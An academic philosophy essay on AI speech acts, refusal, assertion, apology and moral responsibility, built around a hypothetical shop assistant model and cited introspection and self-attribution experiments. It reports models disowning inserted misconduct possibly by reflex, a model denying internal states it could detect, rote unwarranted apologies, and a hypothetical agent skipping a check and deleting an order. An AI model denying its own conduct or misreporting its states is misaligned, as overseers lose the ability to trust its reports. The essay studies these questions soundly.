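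Hornsby and Langton allow that verbs such as "warn" and "refuse" may apply even when the hearer misses the point, but they reserve "illocutionary act", the technical term for what someone does in speaking, for an act that fully succeeds. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which acts to call illocutionary. Schiller, in *Illocutionary Harm*, describes the woman's loss without denying that she refused. Her refusal entitles her to have the man withdraw his advance, and he denies her that.

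Schiller also discusses a case from the philosopher Samia Hesni in which the man understands that the woman is refusing, but tells himself that deep down she wants sex, and ignores her. His understanding makes her no safer, because she needed him to act on her refusal.

### Orders taken as requests

The philosopher Quill Kukla gives hearers more power. In Kukla's main example, Celia manages a factory floor where most of the workers are men. Her job requires her to give orders, and she words them as orders. But because she is a woman, the men respond as if she were asking favours. They often don't comply, and when they do, they expect her to be grateful. Kukla concludes that their response turns her orders into requests, because an utterance doesn't affect anyone's rights or duties unless it changes how people are disposed to behave.

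Townsend's *Discursive Injustice and the Speech of Indigenous Communities* applies this to Uluru, a sandstone monolith in central Australia that is sacred to the Anangu people. The law has recognised them as its owners since 1985, and an elder wrote in a visitor guide, "You shouldn't climb it!" Until the climbing route closed in 2019, tour companies presented climbing as a personal choice, while the park authority maintained the handrails and put up a sign reading "Climb Open". Townsend argues that the prohibition became a mere request.

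McDonald rejects this view. She thinks that speech acts such as promising and ordering exercise a power to change what people owe one another, and that nobody can exercise such a power unintentionally. So Celia tried to give an order and failed, but she didn't make a request. She may not even have failed. If the factory's director disciplines the men for disobeying her, he is treating her words as orders, and it seems odd that his opinion should count for less than theirs.

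In *Whose Uptake Matters?*, Harrison and Tanter (2024) develop a theory on which other people's uptake counts too. They want to keep Kukla's idea that uptake helps determine which act someone performed, but this seems to let a man turn a woman's "no" into consent. They accept that this can happen under some conditions, but argue that we can still judge that he raped her. They add that other members of the community can override his uptake and make her "no" the refusal she intended. This helps when the people around him understand her "no" better than he does. If they all share his prejudice, nobody can override him, which is close to the situation that worried Hornsby and Langton.

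### A "no" read as an error message

Suppose the customer asks Robin for a stranger's address, reads "I won't share that", and assumes the website has a fault. If Robin rejected her request, it did so before she read the reply, so her mistake can't change whether Robin refused in the production sense. But it can affect whether Robin performed the speech act of refusing. On Hornsby and Langton's account, that act didn't fully succeed. On Harrison and Tanter's, it might still count as a refusal if the shop's staff read the log and treat it as one.

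Mistaking the refusal for a fault also makes the customer more likely to try again, when she might otherwise have argued or given up. Since a model's replies vary, she might get the address on her fifth attempt without thinking that she had ignored a refusal.

It is less clear that she wrongs Robin by trying again. Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, suggests that silencing may consist in lacking a power to perform a speech act. Langton uses "power" as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart did, for an ability that rules give people, such as the ability to make a will. If the shop has authorised Robin to turn down requests, Robin has such a power, but holds it on the shop's behalf. A customer who ignores Robin's "no" is then disregarding the shop, and perhaps wronging the stranger whose address she wants.

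The opposite mistake is a bigger problem for Kukla's approach. Suppose every customer reads the keyword filter's fixed apology as a refusal and stops asking. If their response were enough, the filter would have refused them, even though it understood and rejected nothing. Townsend counts it as an advantage that the approach lets groups perform speech acts without having beliefs or intentions of their own. But a company that announces a product has employees who can deliver it and answer questions about it, whereas a keyword filter can do nothing to back up its apology.

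### Keeping score

Robert Brandom, whose account of commitment Fenoglio relies on, makes recognition central to all speech. He compares conversation to a game in which each player keeps score for everyone, including themselves. The score records each speaker's commitments and what they are entitled to say. When the customer writes that her parcel went to the wrong house, Robin should record that she is committed to the shop having sent it. She can't then claim that the shop never posted it, and if Robin asks how she knows where it went, she owes an answer.

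On this view, a commitment is a status, like being married or in debt, and not a state inside the speaker. A speaker undertakes a commitment by doing something that makes it proper for others to enter it in their score. There is no official score, and any scorekeeper can make mistakes, so others may be wrong about what Robin is committed to.

Something can hold a status, such as owner or debtor, without keeping track of anyone's status. A newborn baby can inherit a house and owe tax on it while a guardian does the accounts. But the baby didn't take on the debt by saying anything. Brandom contrasts speakers who take on commitments by what they say with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot doesn't commit itself to the claim that the thing is coloured, because it doesn't understand what follows from "That's red" or what would count against it. On his account, a speaker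 who takes on commitments must also be able to attribute them to others.

Promising shows why. Robin's promise to a customer lapses if she releases Robin from it, so to know what it owes, Robin must keep track of what the customer has said and whether she was entitled to say it. If her neighbour writes "never mind the refund" from his own account, the promise stands. A scaffold could record all this for Robin, much as a guardian keeps a baby's accounts, but the scorekeeping would be the scaffold's, and it would also be Robin's only if the scaffold is part of Robin.

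Language models already do some of this. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, points out that when a model writes that Paris is the capital of France, its answer supports some inferences, rules out others, and changes in response to correction. Leighton calls this responsiveness to norms. It falls short of owning them, because a model that owned them would treat its claims as commitments that others can hold it to. Leighton takes it as widely agreed that models have no beliefs or intentions. Dennett's followers would dispute this, but the distinction between responding to norms and owning them doesn't depend on it. A shop assistant who silently corrects a wrong price when someone points it out is responsive. If she also tells the previous customer that she overcharged him, she is treating the price she quoted as something she has to answer for.

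### What could count as a sanction?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two conditions for a system to assert something, that is, to tell someone that it is so. First, the system's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to match how things are. Second, the agents the system interacts with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

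Butlin and Viebahn hold that a model with only pre-training fails the first condition. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting how a text continues, and if the text is a fairy tale or a crank's blog, the best prediction is often false. So the model's sentences don't have the function of describing things accurately. Further training for "groundedness" or "correctness" may give them this descriptive function, because it rewards accuracy. When Robin writes that a parcel arrived on Monday, the sentence may well have it. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that models with this further training still fail the second condition. They also consider proxy assertions, which people make through an AI system, and the shop may be making one about the parcel.

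The first condition applies only to assertion, since a promise doesn't describe anything. The second seems to apply to promises too, since promising is also a practice governed by norms. So it matters what could count as sanctioning Robin.

The customer could click a thumbs-down button, and the developer would decide whether to use her rating in later training. If it did, the weights would change slightly, but only after the instance that misled her had ended. She could also stop believing Robin and warn her friends. Losing credibility is the usual penalty for careless speakers, and it works because people need others to believe them, but Robin would answer the next customer exactly as before.

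The shop could build something closer to a sanction. Suppose that after three justified complaints, the scaffold takes away Robin's permission to approve refunds, adds a note explaining why, and restores the permission after a month without false statements. If Robin then checked its facts more carefully because of the note, the complaints would have changed its conduct through a rule it had broken. One could object that this is only a feedback loop, and that losing a permission isn't a penalty for something that doesn't mind losing it.

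### Punishing what cannot suffer

In a 2007 paper on autonomous weapons, the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar objection. He argued that we can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, that punishing something means making it suffer, and that we can't make a machine suffer. If a drone killed civilians and a court ordered it locked away for ten years, the victims' families would hardly feel that anyone had been held responsible for the deaths.

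One reply is that penalties can deter without causing suffering. Courts fine companies, which feel nothing, and companies change their behaviour to avoid fines. Arbel and colleagues' penalties for AI agents would work the same way. Sparrow could answer that a fine on a company hurts its owners and managers, who have feelings, whereas Robin has nobody inside it to hurt. But a system that took penalties into account when choosing what to do would be deterred whether or not it felt anything.

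Another reply is that retraining can remove the disposition that caused the harm, which prison often fails to do. This is a good reason to retrain a system, but correcting something isn't punishing it, just as a mechanic doesn't punish a car by replacing its brakes. Punishment also condemns what someone did, and the person can accept or dispute that condemnation, whereas retraining works whatever the system would say about it. The shop's scheme for withdrawing permissions comes closer to punishment, provided that Robin can contest a complaint and get the permission back if Robin was right.

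Sparrow's first premise is also open to doubt. Suppose a monk has given up every attachment and wouldn't mind prison. If he lies to a visitor about the way to the station, she can still demand to know why, and he owes her an apology. Punishing him would be pointless, but he is still answerable for the lie. Sparrow could reply that the monk is at least the kind of being that can suffer. But the visitor's complaint about the lie doesn't depend on his ability to suffer.

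### Whom people blame

People already blame AI systems. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) summarise earlier experiments with mixed results. In studies of driverless cars, people blamed the system more than the human. In a healthcare study they judged the two about equally, and in a farming study they blamed a robot less than a person or a company that made the same decision. Another study found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed it more and held the human less accountable.

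Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments with adults in Britain and the United States, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a story in which someone loses money because of hacked bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss, was to blame for it, and could have foreseen it.

In the first experiment, a user told an AI system to make money, and the system chose to do it by hacking. Participants rated the AI at 80 and the user at 42 for causing the loss, and the AI at 78 and the user at 45 for blame. The effect sizes were 0.78 for causing the loss and 0.66 for blame, where an effect size is the average gap between a participant's two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those gaps.

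The second experiment varied how much the AI decided. When the user told it to hack the accounts, the user got far more blame than the AI (87 against 47, effect size 0.96). When the AI chose the method, it got more blame than the user (74 against 50, effect size 0.48). The ratings hardly changed when it also chose the goal (73 against 49, effect size 0.44).

The third experiment swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. The table combines the blame ratings from the second and third experiments.

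| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the accounts as instructed | 87 | 47 |
| Told the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the accounts | 94 | 74 |

Participants blamed the AI 20 to 40 points less than a human in the same role. The exact gaps are uncertain because the two columns come from separately recruited groups, whose average ages were 38 and 45. However, age alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. People seem to blame whoever chose the crime, but to blame an AI somewhat less than a human for that choice.

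Carro and Lagnado didn't ask participants to rate intention. In the first experiment, 26% of participants' explanations for their answers mentioned intent or foreseeability, and 20% mentioned autonomy. But the stories had already described the AI as choosing its method. The ratings show how people judge an AI they have been told makes decisions, but they are little evidence of whether people would see intentions in a real one.

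The blame ratings are even weaker evidence of who is responsible. In the fifth experiment, the story divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user still asked only for money, but the user's average blame rating fell from 50 to 28. How much the user is to blame can't depend on whether the AI in a story is one piece of software or two. The fourth experiment added a negligent developer, which also lowered the ratings for the user but left those for the AI much the same.

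Our practice of blaming people distinguishes being responsible from being held responsible, although someone influenced by Brandom or Kukla might reply that responsibility is a social status and consists only in being held responsible. We stop blaming a man for hitting his wife when we learn that he was asleep, and we think we were wrong to blame him before. Tollon (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, looks at such excuses and exemptions and concludes that we should take an "objective attitude" to AI systems, managing them without resenting them, for attributability, answerability and accountability alike.

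People can be wrong about Robin in the same way they can be wrong about the sleeping man. If the log shows that Robin deleted the customer's order because the database returned the wrong record, the people who blamed Robin for carelessness were mistaken, no matter how many there were.

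## What would it be for an AI system to own what it did?

Suppose instead that the database had returned the right record, and Robin deleted the customer's order because Robin had skipped a check. Robin then writes to her, "I take full responsibility." That is true only if the deletion was Robin's own act, one Robin can answer for, and not merely something its command caused. Philosophers disagree about what makes an act someone's own. Two accounts describe what happens inside an agent in enough detail to apply to a machine.

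### Endorsing the desire

The first account comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have first-order desires, which are desires to do things, and they also have desires about those desires. A man may want a cigarette and wish that he didn't. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them. On this account, a person's act is fully their own when they act on a desire they want to be moved by.

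Frankfurt compared three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to resist it, and he sides with the wish to resist. When the craving overcomes him, he can truly say that a force other than his own will made him take the drug. The willing addict is glad of his craving. He couldn't stop if he tried, but Frankfurt still holds him responsible because he endorses the desire that moves him. The third addict doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act. Frankfurt calls this addict a wanton, but says a wanton may reason very well about how to get what it wants.

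To own the deletion in Frankfurt's sense, Robin would need something that works like a desire, such as a disposition to clear accounts quickly. It would also have to represent that disposition and favour being moved by it. Skill at planning isn't evidence of this, since a wanton can plan. The sentence "I care about tidy records" isn't evidence either, because training can produce it without connecting it to the disposition. A developer could get better evidence by secretly training Robin to skip checks more often. If Robin noticed the new habit and tried to counteract it, perhaps by adding a reminder to its notes, it would resemble the unwilling addict. If it skipped the checks and never reacted, it would look more like a wanton.

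The standard objection, which Gary Watson raised in 1975, is that a second-order desire is only another desire. If the man's wish for a cigarette doesn't represent what he really wants just because he has it, it is unclear why his wish about that wish should. Frankfurt later answered that endorsement is complete when a person is satisfied with it and has no inclination to change it. But people can be satisfied with values that someone else gave them, and this is the main difficulty when the agent is a machine.

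### Taking responsibility for a mechanism

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the second account in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They start from a kind of case that Frankfurt invented. A surgeon has secretly put a device in a voter's brain. If the voter starts to lean away from the surgeon's preferred candidate, the device will make him choose that candidate. He chooses that candidate without the device ever acting. He couldn't have chosen otherwise, yet the vote seems to be his own. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that ownership depends on the mechanism that actually produced the act. Here that was the voter's ordinary deliberation, which would have responded to different reasons if nobody had interfered. By the same reasoning, Robin could own its decision to withhold an address even if a classifier would have blocked the address anyway.

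Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism that produces an action to be reasons-responsive and to be the agent's own. Responsiveness sets a strict standard for recognising reasons and a lenient one for acting on them. The mechanism has to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral reasons. Robin would fail this standard if it kept an order's record because of one open complaint but deleted it when there were three. The mechanism doesn't have to act on every reason it recognises, but there must be some situation in which it would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

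Current models probably pass the lenient part, since the models that Pattison and colleagues tested helped people evade bad rules about six times as often as good ones. It is more doubtful that they pass the strict part, because over 40% of the refusals did not address whether the rule deserved to be followed.

A mechanism becomes the agent's own when the agent takes responsibility for it. This has three parts:

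- The agent sees itself as a source of effects in the world.
- It accepts that others may fairly praise or blame it for how it acts.
- It holds this view of itself because of the evidence.

Children reach this point gradually. A girl whose parents scold her for breaking a window learns that her throw broke it and that people may fairly object to what she did. She doesn't have to go through this again for each act, because she has taken responsibility for acting on her own deliberation in general.

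Developers could easily train Robin to write sentences that express the first two attitudes, but the requirement of evidence is harder to meet. If Robin writes "I take full responsibility" after every complaint, even those about things the courier did, its view of itself doesn't depend on what it did. So one test of ownership is whether a model can distinguish what it did from what others did in its name.

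### Sampling and choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that present language models can't own anything they write. He starts from the claim that moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency". A man who deliberately deceives a friend can be blamed because the deceit expresses a course he has committed himself to, but a man who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure can't be, because the movement expresses no commitment.

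The next premise is that such agency needs two capacities. One is intrinsic intentionality, which Searle also required. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for the people who use it, and when the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, not made a mistake. The other is self-attributed action, the capacity to take one's acts as one's own and later acknowledge or repudiate them. Keshet then equates this agency with the free will that responsibility requires. Finally, he claims that transformers, the type of network behind almost all language models, have neither capacity. It follows that they aren't appropriate subjects of moral responsibility, which stays with the people and institutions that build and use them.

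His case for the last premise draws partly on how models produce text. The network gives every possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The temperature T sets how much the software's random draw favours high scores. Keshet says that the resulting variability may look like choosing among alternatives, but that randomness only makes the output indeterminate and doesn't make the system its author.

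He is right that a random draw can't make an act one's own, but it doesn't follow that a random draw stops an act from being one's own. Suppose Robin has only two possible next tokens, one beginning a refusal and one beginning compliance, and the refusal scores 2 points higher. At T = 1 Robin refuses 88% of the time. At T = 0.25 it refuses 99.97% of the time, and if the software always picks the token with the higher score, it always refuses. The network and its scores are the same in all three cases. If Robin doesn't own the refusal when chance plays no part, chance can't be the reason. If it does own the refusal then, adding a little chance shouldn't matter much, just as a woman who can't decide between two restaurants and tosses a coin has still chosen where to eat. Chance matters more when the two tokens score about the same and nothing in the network favours the reply that came out.

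Keshet also claims that training teaches a model only to predict the next token, and that sampling plays no part in it. That is true of pre-training but not of later training, in which developers score replies that the model has sampled. Prediction therefore isn't the only thing that shaped these models, though this doesn't prove that they understand what they write.

#### Functionalists and compatibilists

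In an appendix, Keshet answers several opponents. Against Dennett, he says that treating a system as having beliefs may help to predict it without making those beliefs meaningful for the system. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, so anything with the right organisation has it. Keshet replies that equivalent inputs and outputs don't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists also require the right causal roles inside the system, so they don't think matching inputs and outputs is enough either. Keshet also says that no functional organisation is enough without intrinsic significance, which is what functionalists deny.

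Compatibilists hold that an act can be free even if earlier events determined it, as long as it came about in the right way. Keshet accepts this, but says that statistical correlations govern a model's behaviour "rather than reasons-responsive control". On Fischer and Ravizza's account the two are compatible, because a mechanism is responsive if its output would change when the reasons changed, whatever it is made of. A person might respond to reasons even though a neuroscientist could describe their deliberation as cells firing at certain rates.

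Keshet's last opponent points to the moral arguments that models write. Keshet answers that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. Someone could test this by showing the model both passages and seeing whether it gives one up and then acts accordingly.

Keshet's argument is strongest on intentionality. A reader who agrees with Searle that running a program can't give a system's states meaning will accept the conclusion however the system behaves. The claim about self-attribution is more open to evidence. Keshet says each output comes from a computation that "does not involve self-reference or ownership", and researchers have looked inside models for something close to self-reference.

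### The disowned word

Anyone with the right access to a model can write part of its reply, which developers call prefilling. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used prefilling to study how a model tells its own words from words inserted into its reply. He showed Claude models a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then replaced the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually said it was an accident.

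The models could have worked this out by rereading the sentence and noticing that "bread" was an unlikely answer. To test whether they also consulted their own earlier states, Lindsey planted the concept of bread in the network. He recorded the hidden states just before a model replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for a hundred other words. He then added the difference to the hidden states while the model read the sentence about the painting. The model now tended to say it had meant the word, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

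Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, he planted a randomly chosen concept instead, to check that interference alone didn't produce the effect. Planting the right concept after the word, during the follow-up question, didn't produce a similar effect. He also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence. In Claude Opus 4.1, disavowals fell significantly when he intervened slightly past the middle of the network. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many other models showed smaller ones.

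The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Lindsey compared the models at whichever strength and layer worked best for each, which tends to inflate the results. He also counted a reply as owning the word if the model claimed to have meant it but then backed down. He used only one wording of the question. The setup is also artificial, since concepts aren't planted in models in ordinary use. In a related experiment, he told the models that he might plant a thought and asked whether they noticed one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the thought in only about 20% of trials, though it raised no false alarms in 100 trials where no thought was planted.

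Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, and doesn't rely on the model reading its own output. The model must also register the state before reporting it, which he says his experiments support only indirectly. The experiment with the disowned word is good evidence of causal dependence, because the model's answer changed when its earlier state changed. Keshet doesn't discuss this result, which is evidence against his claim that no self-reference takes place.

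But the state that the model consulted may not have been an intention. Lindsey planted the concept while the model was reading, so the model may later have judged that "bread" suited what it had read. The model's ability to copy the sentence shows that it retained the words, but not that it retained its impression of them. When the trick worked, the model owned a word it had never chosen. Ruth would make the same mistake if she relied on an entry that David had forged in her diary.

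#### Noticing that something is wrong

Later researchers found a similar sensitivity in open models, along with reasons for caution. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen detected an injection in 54% of its usable replies and Llama in 32%, and neither reported one in a few dozen trials where nothing was injected. They named the right concept at most 14% of the time. When Qwen named a wrong one, the answer was "apple" in 75% of cases, whatever the injected concept was.

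Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it was. They compare this to a 1977 theory of human introspection, on which people also invent explanations of their own thinking. Lindsey's result with the disowned word seems to require a more specific ability, since the planted concept had to match the word. The two tasks may rely on different mechanisms, and Lindsey found that they depended on different layers.

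What a model reports about itself also depends heavily on its training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a version of Gemma 3 with only pre-training claimed to detect a planted thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The ability to tell the difference appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies, but not after training on good examples alone. When the researchers suppressed the direction associated with refusal in the finished model, detection rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7%. So the model had been denying states it could detect. Training can also have the opposite effect. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), direct training taught a model with 7 billion weights to report planted concepts it had not seen in training. A developer can therefore make a model more or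 less willing to report on itself, so its willingness alone is poor evidence of its internal states.

#### Whose work is this?

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied longer passages and didn't plant anything in the network. They asked models trivial questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other answer, either in the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply or as a whole earlier turn. After the model had continued, they asked it whether any of its text had come from someone else.

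Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written itself. It detected considerably more when questioned more explicitly. Whether it disowned inserted text was nearly unrelated to whether it went along with it. When the text was inserted in its reasoning, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in about half the trials, and in half of those it still said that the reasoning was its own. When the text was inserted at the start of its reply, it often continued in the same direction and then said that someone else had written the insertion.

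When the model returns to its usual preference, it looks a little like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who sides with one desire against another. But a strong first-order preference would also make the model return, without any second-order attitude. Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether the model disowned a passage, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it changed course.

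On longer records of work, how well models recognized their own work varied with the model and the material. Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own programming work from other models' but did little better than chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. On the programming tasks, Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work that had succeeded. Some models also picked up on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the text. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models use superficial cues "rather than a deep notion of self-authorship".

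The researchers also inserted records of serious misconduct, and Opus 4.5 said that 88% of them were not its own. But the researchers had no examples of misconduct that Opus 4.5 had really committed, so nobody knows whether it would have disowned those too. The result doesn't show that Opus 4.5 remembered what it had done, because it may tend to deny misconduct whether or not it was responsible.

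Even perfect recognition of one's acts would not amount to owning them. A woman who insults someone in her sleep may recognise her voice on a recording and still rightly say that she didn't mean it. Ownership doesn't require remembering the act either, since a man who insulted his host while drunk may owe him an apology even if he remembers nothing the next day. Recognition matters more on Fischer and Ravizza's account, because an agent that can't tell its own conduct from other people's has little evidence on which to base its view of itself. Current models have only part of what that account requires, and that part is unreliable.

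### Values that someone else installed

Suppose a future Robin recognises its own acts, responds to reasons and endorses the values it acts on. One could still object that the values belong to its developer. Alfred Mele's example of Ann and Beth, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), supports this objection. Ann is a philosopher who works obsessively because she has come to value philosophy above everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Her dean secretly hires brainwashers, who give Beth the same values as Ann. Beth now works as hard as Ann and wholeheartedly endorses doing so. On Frankfurt's account, her work is as much her own as Ann's. Most people think it isn't, or at least not yet, and Mele concludes that ownership depends on how a person came to have their values as well as on how their attitudes now fit together.

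Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä applied Mele's view to machines in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). They argue that even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires would lack autonomy, because other people engineered its goals. Improving the robot's abilities could not make it autonomous, since the problem is how it acquired them.

The obvious reply is that nobody chooses their first values. Parents teach children to be honest long before the children can assess the reasons for it, and we still treat an honest adult's honesty as her own. Mele's Beth already had values and the ability to reflect on them, and the brainwashers bypassed both. A network has no values to override before training, so its first training is more like an upbringing than like what happened to Beth. Retraining a deployed Robin that already had settled values would be closer to Beth's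 case.

Derk Pereboom's argument in *Living without Free Will* (2001) shows that this reply can backfire. He describes four versions of a murder by a man called Plum, who meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility each time. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's thinking from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trained him strictly as a child. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom thinks that Plum isn't responsible in the first version, and that no difference between one version and the next is big enough to make him responsible. If he is right, comparing training with upbringing can't show that machines are responsible, because ordinary people aren't responsible either, in the sense of deserving blame for what they do.

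Someone who rejects that conclusion has to find a difference between cases in the series. One possible difference is whether the agent can revise its values after receiving them. A strict upbringing usually leaves a child able to meet other people, notice where her parents were wrong and slowly change. JoJo's upbringing by a sadist left him unable to do this, which is why Wolf doubts that he is responsible. A deployed model can criticise a value in conversation, sometimes very well, but the criticism does not carry over to later conversations unless a developer uses it in training or the scaffold stores it. Engineers could change this, so the difference counts against the agency of present systems but does not support Hakli and Mäkelä's claim that no robot could ever qualify.

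### Why a chatbot's apology falls short

An apology is also supposed to include a promise to change after a mistake. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, describe telling Microsoft's Copilot that it had given a wrong answer a few days earlier, which had cost the user $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, understood how frustrating this was and wanted to help make things right, even though it had no information about what the question had been.

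They measure such replies against what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind, which has twelve features. The apologiser acknowledges the facts, accepts responsibility and is the one who was actually responsible. They name each harm and the principle it violated, share the victim's commitment to that principle, treat the victim as a moral agent, and regret the act unconditionally. The apology reaches the victim. The apologiser also commits to reform and redress, means what they say, and feels appropriate sorrow or guilt. At the other extreme is a rote apology, such as the recorded apology for the delay that a bank plays to callers on hold.

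Few human apologies have all twelve features, and Smith offers them as an ideal, so falling short doesn't prove that a chatbot can't apologise. Magnus and colleagues give two further arguments that it can't. The first is that apologising requires first-person attitudes. Someone who hears "I am angry" concludes that the speaker is angry and doesn't adopt the thought "I am angry". Magnus and colleagues think that chatbots only echo first-person sentences from their training text. The experiments on self-attribution weaken this argument somewhat, because some models' reports about themselves depend on their own states. But in those experiments, Lindsey's models also apologised for saying "bread", which they hadn't done.

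The second argument is that an apology repairs a relationship, and only someone who can decide to behave differently can do that. Chatbots often keep nothing from one conversation to the next. Even if a chatbot does better later, that doesn't show that its apology expressed a decision to change. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, justified or not. A person who did this would only be smoothing things over, and Magnus and colleagues add that a chatbot doesn't even want to do that.

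Magnus and colleagues also ask whether users could simply pretend that the apology is real. Pretending that a chatbot asserts things can help users learn about the world, much as people use Orion's belt to find other stars without believing in the hunter. But users normally learn nothing from pretending that it apologises, except what to imagine about the chatbot. The exception they allow is a chatbot that apologised more for graver errors and declined to apologise when it had done nothing wrong, because its apologies would carry information.

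Robin could go further than that with the right scaffold. It could state from the log which record it deleted and which check it skipped, restore the record, and add a rule to its notes that makes later instances run the check. That would give the customer the facts, some redress and a kind of reform, none of which "I take full responsibility" provides by itself. Guilt would still be missing, and whether Robin shares the principle it broke depends on how the disputes about ownership are resolved. Many customers would accept the restored record as enough for a lost order. But a man whose wife died because an AI system gave her the wrong dose would want someone to understand what they had done to him, and adding a rule to the system's notes wouldn't provide that understanding.

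### What developers ask for

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a document it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to take ownership of its choices and their consequences, and to respond to its mistakes as a mature adult would, by caring about the effects and trying to learn, without anxiety or self-punishment. Anthropic answers the objection from training by saying that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and that it hopes Claude's actions can be a coherent and endorsed expression of who Claude is. This is close to Frankfurt's account, and Mele's Beth is a problem for it. Anthropic concedes part of the point by saying that it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement of the document as strong evidence that the document is right, since training on the document shaped the endorsement.

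The constitution also lets Claude act as a conscientious objector. Claude may disagree with its users, the businesses that deploy it and Anthropic, and it may decline tasks it judges sufficiently wrong. It may not deceive anyone, sabotage the work, or resist shutdown or retraining, and its objection should aim at not taking part rather than controlling the outcome. This permission gives Claude room to object, which, on Caponetto's analysis, separates a refusal from an announcement of disobedience.

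The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on ranked authority. Instructions from OpenAI outrank those from developers, which outrank those from users. The assistant should pursue only the goals that these instructions and the Spec give it, and should not act on its own initiative to enforce morality or the law. When an assistant built this way refuses a user's dangerous request, it is following a higher-ranking rule. Anthropic considered training Claude merely to conform in this way and decided against it. It worried, among other things, that such a model would refuse to help build a weapon only because a document forbade it, and would have no other reason to refuse if it stopped caring about the document.

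The developers' documents don't establish that Claude owns its refusals and OpenAI's models don't. A civil servant who believes in following lawful instructions owns her obedience, and following orders has rarely been accepted as an excuse. On Frankfurt's account, a model that endorsed keeping to its instructions would likewise own what it did under them. A model trained to write about conscience might also have none, since a developer's document describes what the developer is aiming for and not what the training produced. To check what the training produced, a tester could give both kinds of model a harmful request that no rule covers, remove every mention of the rules from the context, and vary how much harm the request would do. A model that declined only when the harm was serious would be responding to the harm itself, whichever document its developer had written.

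## Who answers for what an AI system does?

An AI system that can't own what it did can still harm people. If Robin deletes an order by skipping a check, the customer can complain to the shop, to the company that trained the model, or to whoever wrote the scaffold. Each may reply that it did its own job properly and couldn't have known what Robin would do. If all these replies are true, nobody seems to be responsible for the customer's loss. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

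### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that learning machines upset the usual way of deciding who is responsible for what a machine does. In his view, people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the instructions determine who had control. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because candles aren't supposed to explode.

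A machine that learns while in use fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The building's operators gave no command that caused the delay. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. It wasn't an ordinary defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be justly responsible for what they do, and he thinks society can't realistically give them up.

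Matthias's argument needs some adjustment for language models, because a deployed model has usually stopped learning and its developer can test the same model that customers will use. But no test covers every conversation, or the notes and tools that each deployment adds, so the developer can still fail to meet his condition about knowledge.

One reply is that most supposed responsibility gaps are cases of ordinary carelessness, because the people who choose to use an unpredictable machine control the risk even if they can't predict the particular error. A zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage open is at fault even if he doesn't know which visitor it will bite. Matthias partly concedes this when he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

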